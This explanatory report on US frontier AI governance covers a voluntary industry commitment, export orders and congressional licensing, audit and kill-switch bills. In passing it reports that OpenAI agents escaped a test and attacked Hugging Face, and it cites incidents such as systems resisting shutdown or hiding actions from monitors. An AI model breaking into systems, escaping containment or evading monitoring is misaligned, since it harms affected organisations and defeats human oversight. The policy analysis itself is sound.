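### Four layers of promises

By September several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and some of their chief executives were calling for slower development. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control. Each company should have:

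1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training, so unlike a review before release, it should catch accidents inside the company. But a company can have several of these layers and still fail. OpenAI had a safety committee and monitoring systems when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

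The outside evaluators also have less power than "independent" implies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they work without uniform rules, depend on the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. Evaluators also told NPR that a model's behaviour in a test may reveal little about what it will do elsewhere. An auditor can far more reliably establish whether a company ran its monitoring system than whether its model is safe.

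The document creates no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Illinois had already required outside audits of the largest developers.

#### Can a public promise be enforced?

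The libertarian Cato Institute considers the commitment more enforceable than its wording suggests. Because the companies made their promises publicly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks them. The FTC could easily pursue a developer that told customers it had an outside auditor but never hired one. Cato prefers this approach to licensing because companies can adapt their methods and choose their own auditors.

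The argument works for promises that someone can check, but it works badly for a promise of "robust" controls, because a company and the FTC could disagree in good faith about what "robust" means. A company could also withdraw from the commitment openly, which would deceive nobody. The FTC would also have to be willing to act, and when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

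State attorneys general may be more likely enforcers. California's suit already relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances about testing, and the new commitment gives states another set of assurances to compare with what companies do.

Cato's own complaint is that the document lists the companies' duties but puts no limits on the government. A developer that falls short might face an FTC lawsuit or another export order, but it cannot tell which, or whether a good audit would protect it.

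### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export order, the staged release of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, described it to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The term "de facto licensing", in its ordinary sense, fits the largest developers. OpenAI wanted to release a model, waited because officials asked it to, and released it once they agreed. The term applies even if OpenAI could lawfully have refused. It doesn't fit smaller companies or developers of open models, who can apparently still release what they like.

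#### The risk of favouritism

Officials who approve products without published criteria can help friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress imagines them giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or delaying a company when the president's family has invested in its competitor. It gives no evidence that anything like this has happened.

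Anthropic's history with the administration is the main reason for suspicion. In February the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* attributes this to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the government were already litigating the designation in two federal courts when the export letter arrived. Anthropic claimed that other companies' models could do what officials feared from Fable 5. If so, it is fair to ask why only Anthropic received an order.

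Later events count against retaliation as the motive. Within two weeks, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model. They also reviewed a Google model, and they lifted Anthropic's restrictions after less than three weeks. An administration set on punishing Anthropic could have kept the licence requirement much longer. Retaliation remains possible, but a hurried reaction to an alarming report explains the order at least as well.

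#### The security risk

Officials had good reason to worry. Mythos had shown in April that a model could find large numbers of serious software flaws. Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis but thinks public evidence supported the fear that foreign intelligence services would use such models. Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak one day. If officials believed someone had just found one, waiting months for a new statute would have been reckless. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

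This justifies an emergency power better than it justifies the way officials used it. They never published their evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether they had found a universal jailbreak or the minor trick that Anthropic described. Nationality was also a poor measure of danger. As written, the order let an American criminal use Fable 5 but barred a British hospital's security team. It reduced the risk from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American.

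### Who controls the officials?

In June 2026 the government showed that it can stop a frontier model within hours, whereas California still needs a court's help to change anything at OpenAI. By that measure, public bodies gained more control over AI developers that month than any state law had given them.

But the public gained very little control over the officials. California's rules for suspending driverless cars are at least public, and a company can demand a hearing. The Commerce Department sent its letter privately and gave no details of its concern. The public read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, because such letters do not need the approvals that an ordinary licence application needs.

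Members of both parties objected at that hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Their objections put pressure on officials but did not get the framework published.

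The courts offer limited help. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the order ended a week later, so a short restriction can cause harm and end before a judge rules. If officials only ask a developer to wait, as they asked OpenAI, there may be no order to challenge. By its own terms, the executive order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Decisions that are too lenient are even harder to challenge. A company that loses a product has a reason to sue, but a citizen who thinks the government has cleared a dangerous model would struggle to find a legal claim. That citizen might not even know about the review, because neither the government nor the developer has to disclose that it took place or publish the results. Officials under pressure to keep ahead of China could therefore approve a model despite bad test results without voters finding out.

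Secret approval might still make people safer than no approval if the testers are competent and officials act on what they find, but nobody outside the process can judge whether either condition holds. Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days, yet it still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe ones, provided the power comes from a statute with a transparent and fair process. Several bills in Congress would create such a power.

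## Bills in Congress that would license developers, models or auditors

The bills that would give officials this power follow three years of debate about licensing AI. Only one bill would require a permit to build an advanced model. Most would not require developers to hold a licence, and the main bipartisan bill in the House would license their auditors instead.

### From licences to compulsory tests

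Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework, which would also have let injured people sue AI companies, so a licence would not have protected a developer from paying for harm. The framework never became law. Altman later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring developers to get approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous.

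Hawley and Blumenthal then proposed compulsory testing in a bill dated 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The energy secretary could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

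The text on Congress.wiki bars anyone from deploying such a model without complying with these duties. Developers must take part in the tests but need not pass them, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model with terrible results. The department would use the results to help write a plan for permanent oversight, which would be due within 360 days and would have to cover licensing. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation.

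### The bills compared

The table adds five proposals from 2026 to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. "Operations" means computing operations used in training.

| Proposal | What needs permission, and from whom | Threshold | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Release of a model, open only to developers in the Energy Department's programme | More than 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | Bad test results block nothing |
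| FRONTIER Act | Auditors need a licence from the Commerce Department; developers only register | For licensed audits: more than 10^26 operations, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Up to $1 million a day; for defying an emergency order, up to $10 million a day, and prison if wilful | A hearing in the department, then a federal court in Washington |
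| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, but Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Over $100 million in computing costs and at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | A petition to the department within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Secure AI Act | Nothing, but the National Security Agency gets access 21 days before release | Strong performance on tasks that pose serious national risks | At least $100,000 a day | The agency cannot block a release |
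| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development and release, from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Set by the department | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | The sponsors' summary mentions none |
| Senate draft | Nothing, as far as aides have described it, but the government could block a release | The most advanced capabilities | Undisclosed | Federal court |

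#### The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Saxena reports that they split the draft into smaller bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees at once. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

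Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. Each year it must hire an outside auditor, who doesn't need a licence, to check that it follows the framework.

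Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model. As in New York, the filing covers the company's owners and contact details, not the model's dangers, and the bill gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company spending billions on AI could easily pay.

The licence applies to the organisations that assess the very largest developers. The Commerce Department must find that an organisation is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for judging risk before licensing it. The organisation must report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are good enough. It sends each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot have it softened before officials see it.

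Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that receives a bad report only has to say what it intends to do about the problems. It can keep selling the model unless the department's future rules require it to fix them or the danger is serious enough for an emergency order. This makes the review weaker than a required crash test, since a car that fails one cannot go on sale. An executive of Fathom, the nonprofit that backed California's SB 813, nonetheless compares the review to an "independent crash test" in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

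The standard is also loose. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who thought a model would speed up cancer research could accept some chance that it would help a terrorist make a virus. Many safety decisions involve this kind of trade-off, but the bill gives no method for weighing benefits against risk.

#### Emergency orders

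The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 covers. The suspension could be partial, for instance stopping a model from running hacking agents but allowing its other uses.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the department must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and is renewable. The department must publish final orders, with redactions if necessary, and send every order to Congress within three days.

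This process is much fairer than the one behind the June export order, but courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could also begin and end before a judge considered it.

The bill would bar officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited a lesser danger could still try to use export law, and would then face fewer limits than if they had declared an emergency.

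#### The kill switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies offering the most expensive AI systems to be able to cut off individual users, stop a system from answering, or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after a "covered incident", such as a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department would have to choose a proportionate response and consider the risk of disrupting hospitals, power grids and other critical services.

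Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may not cover such an attack, because it covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and the attack began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. It would be safer for the bill to state that a test ends when agents escape.

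The FRONTIER Act covers such cases more clearly because it makes any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June, so the company might have had to report weeks before the attack.

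#### A permit, or a ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new department has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would also issue permits for working on advanced AI, decide what counts as "advanced" and have complete access to developers' data centres, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

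Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. States already have this power but almost never use it. A federal version would apply wherever a company was incorporated, so a Delaware developer could not avoid it by reincorporating in Nevada.

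The main problem is that the definition of superintelligence is too vague for a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors could argue that some current models qualify, while developers would point to ordinary work that the models still do badly.

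#### Testing without approval, and a duty of care

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make the executive order's voluntary testing compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bill as a checkpoint without a formal licence. The National Security Agency would test models and share its advice, but developers could ignore it and could release their models after 21 days even if the tests weren't finished. Developers would also have to enter their models in a public registry before release.

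The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has worked with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a possible compromise. According to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, it would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain unsafe models. These provisions would complement each other, because the duty could cover decisions made long before release and a block could stop a model before it hurt anyone. In September the senators were still negotiating who would run the tests and how much power the government would have.

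### What would happen to state laws

Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, may decide whether any of these bills passes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte and Trahan's narrower June draft would have displaced only state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, and only for three years.

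The FRONTIER Act would restrict state law on fewer subjects, but with no time limit. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, which are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" these laws. A state might still argue that the bill leaves its existing duties in place because they are not "new".

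The bill could leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its pre-emption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would then have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the department would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce their own versions of those duties. Congress could easily fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

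States would keep their general laws, so California's nuisance and unfair-competition suit against OpenAI should survive. They would also keep laws protecting children from AI systems. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and enforce the federal penalties. A state could still sue a developer that broke its framework, but could not demand a stricter one.

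In a summary dated 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the clause to a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Lieu also wants a floor. This would deny developers much of what they hope to gain from pre-emption, since New York could still require more than Texas. It would also give the public some protection against a weak federal agency, because states could respond if the federal government failed to act.

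### After the November elections

None of these bills has become law, and any that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Democrats won control of the House in November, which improves the prospects of some of the bills but leaves little time to pass others.

- **AI Risk Evaluation Act:** it does not appear to have advanced since 2025.
- **FRONTIER Act:** it went to two House committees in July. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but by late November Trahan had not published the text of her revised version.
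- **AI Kill Switch Act:** it is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before the new Congress begins.
- **Secure AI Act:** King & Spalding thought in July that it was unlikely to pass this session in its current form.
- **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:** it has gained support among progressives since the elections, but Wilkins doubts whether moderate Democrats will back it.
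- **Senate draft:** its authors had published no text by mid-September and do not appear to have introduced a bill since.

A Democratic House could pass a stricter bill next year, but President Trump could veto it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and dismissed industry leaders' requests for a slowdown. He might still sign a bill that overrode state laws, so Republicans have a reason to demand that override in exchange for federal safety powers.

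### What Dario Amodei wants

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published two sets of proposals that go beyond most of these bills. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure laws had been right when AI's dangers were still uncertain, but that the evidence now justified binding rules. He proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Either a public agency or private organisations authorised by the government could run the tests.

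Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Officials could block a model only for risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or for automated AI research that made those dangers worse. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Anthropic also opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its proposal.

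On 30 November Amodei proposed controls that start earlier. Common Dreams reports that developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before continuing, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.

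The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. If a developer would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait could stretch that to nine months. If automation cut the interval to one month, the same wait would stretch it to four. So the wait would slow development most when AI was improving fastest, which is when people would most need the time. It would do less if developers could keep making rapid progress with the models they already had.

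Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Conservatives also have doubts. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

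Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but not with Anthropic's lobbying. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if catastrophic harm was imminent. If that is right, Anthropic lobbied for a weaker power than its chief executive says is necessary. The company could answer this criticism by publicly backing a bill that contains the essay's proposals.

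### Is permission better than punishment?

The case for acting before a model is released depends on harms that damages awarded afterward cannot undo, such as deaths in an engineered epidemic or the spread of a dangerous model's weights.

Requiring permission also delays safe models along with dangerous ones. Suppose that one new model in 100 would cause a $500 billion disaster and that reviewing each model costs society $3 billion in delayed benefits. Reviewing 100 models then costs $300 billion. A test that caught 60% of dangerous models would prevent an expected $300 billion in damage, just enough to break even, while one that caught 30% would prevent only $150 billion. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why the quality of the tests matters.

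#### Who would do the testing?

Good evaluators are scarce, and the bills do little to produce more. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line among its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write standards for frameworks and for licensing auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor starting one year after the first suitable one got its licence. If the bill passed in December 2026 and the office used its full 180 days, that duty would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest.

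This is a reason to fund the office and start training evaluators now. The government has already tested frontier models and restricted some of them, so officials are making these judgements anyway, and a statute could at least make them give their reasons.

#### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

A licence can also keep out competitors. Conditions that cost $20 million a year to meet would take 0.2% of a large developer's $10 billion annual budget, but 20% of a start-up's $100 million budget. Large developers might therefore welcome rules that look strict, and their lobbyists would have more chances than a start-up's to shape them.

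Much of this objection does not apply to the 2026 bills because of their thresholds. A start-up with $100 million to spend would not have to hire a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's proposal would normally exempt it too. The permit bill is riskier for small companies because a department could lower the threshold.

The greater danger may be that regulators approve too much. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, and fear that Amodei's plan would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Under the FRONTIER Act, a favourable report might likewise reassure investors and customers even if the assessor had missed the most serious risk.

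For that reason, a licence or a good audit should not protect a developer from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such protection and preserves generally applicable state laws, so families could still sue them for negligence. But it protects licensed auditors from nearly all claims if a catastrophe happens. Victims could sue an auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that was merely careless could lose its licence but would not have to compensate victims.

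Auditors may need some protection from liability, because few firms would risk bankruptcy over a catastrophe caused by someone else's model. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance, would leave auditors with a stronger reason to be careful.

#### Could officials refuse unfairly?

An official who can refuse a license can use that power to punish opponents, as critics of the June export order feared. Written findings, deadlines and court review make this harder. The FRONTIER Act has all three, though court review may come late. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, would give far more discretion to a cabinet secretary, presumably appointed by the president. If it passed next year, it would give control of AI permits to an administration whose president doubts the danger the bill addresses.

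### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegated checks

The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. Boeing engineers could therefore approve parts of a Boeing aircraft on the government's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and employees who knew this hid it from the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

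In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. It cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA also had the power to ground the aircraft, but let it keep flying until after the second crash, even though its own analysis after the first had estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

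This is strong evidence against letting developers certify their own models, but weaker evidence against all delegation. Under much the same system, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Delegation worked for most aircraft, whose designs engineers understood well, but failed for new software that the manufacturer had a financial reason to describe as minor. Frontier models are more like that software than like the well-understood designs.

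Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would work for separate organisations and report directly to the government, which avoids the FAA's worst mistake. But developers would still choose and pay them, so they would have the same conflict of interest as today's outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could instead collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor itself.

AI companies have instead proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. Such a body could hire people who understand frontier models, but developers might end up writing the standards they have to meet. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, and two of the planes later crashed, so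 Congress ought to insist that a public agency approve the AI standards and do some of the tests itself.

### Should the law regulate the company or the model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies fits the problems of 2026 well. Oversight of the whole company can cover how it secures its tests, whether its monitoring works and what its unreleased models are doing, which a review before release cannot. The FRONTIER Act follows much of this approach, since its licensed auditors must examine a developer's governance and internal use of models as well as its products.

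But the bill still starts by counting a model's training operations, so it could miss a developer whose models gain their abilities in other ways. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold number of operations but not lower it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The size tests create another gap, because a developer needs a licensed auditor only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on research but sold nothing would not count as "large". It could train the most capable model in the world and use it internally without publishing a safety framework or hiring any auditor, although officials could still issue an emergency order if they learned of the danger. Applying the rules to developers that exceed either threshold, as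 Anthropic's proposal does, would close this gap.
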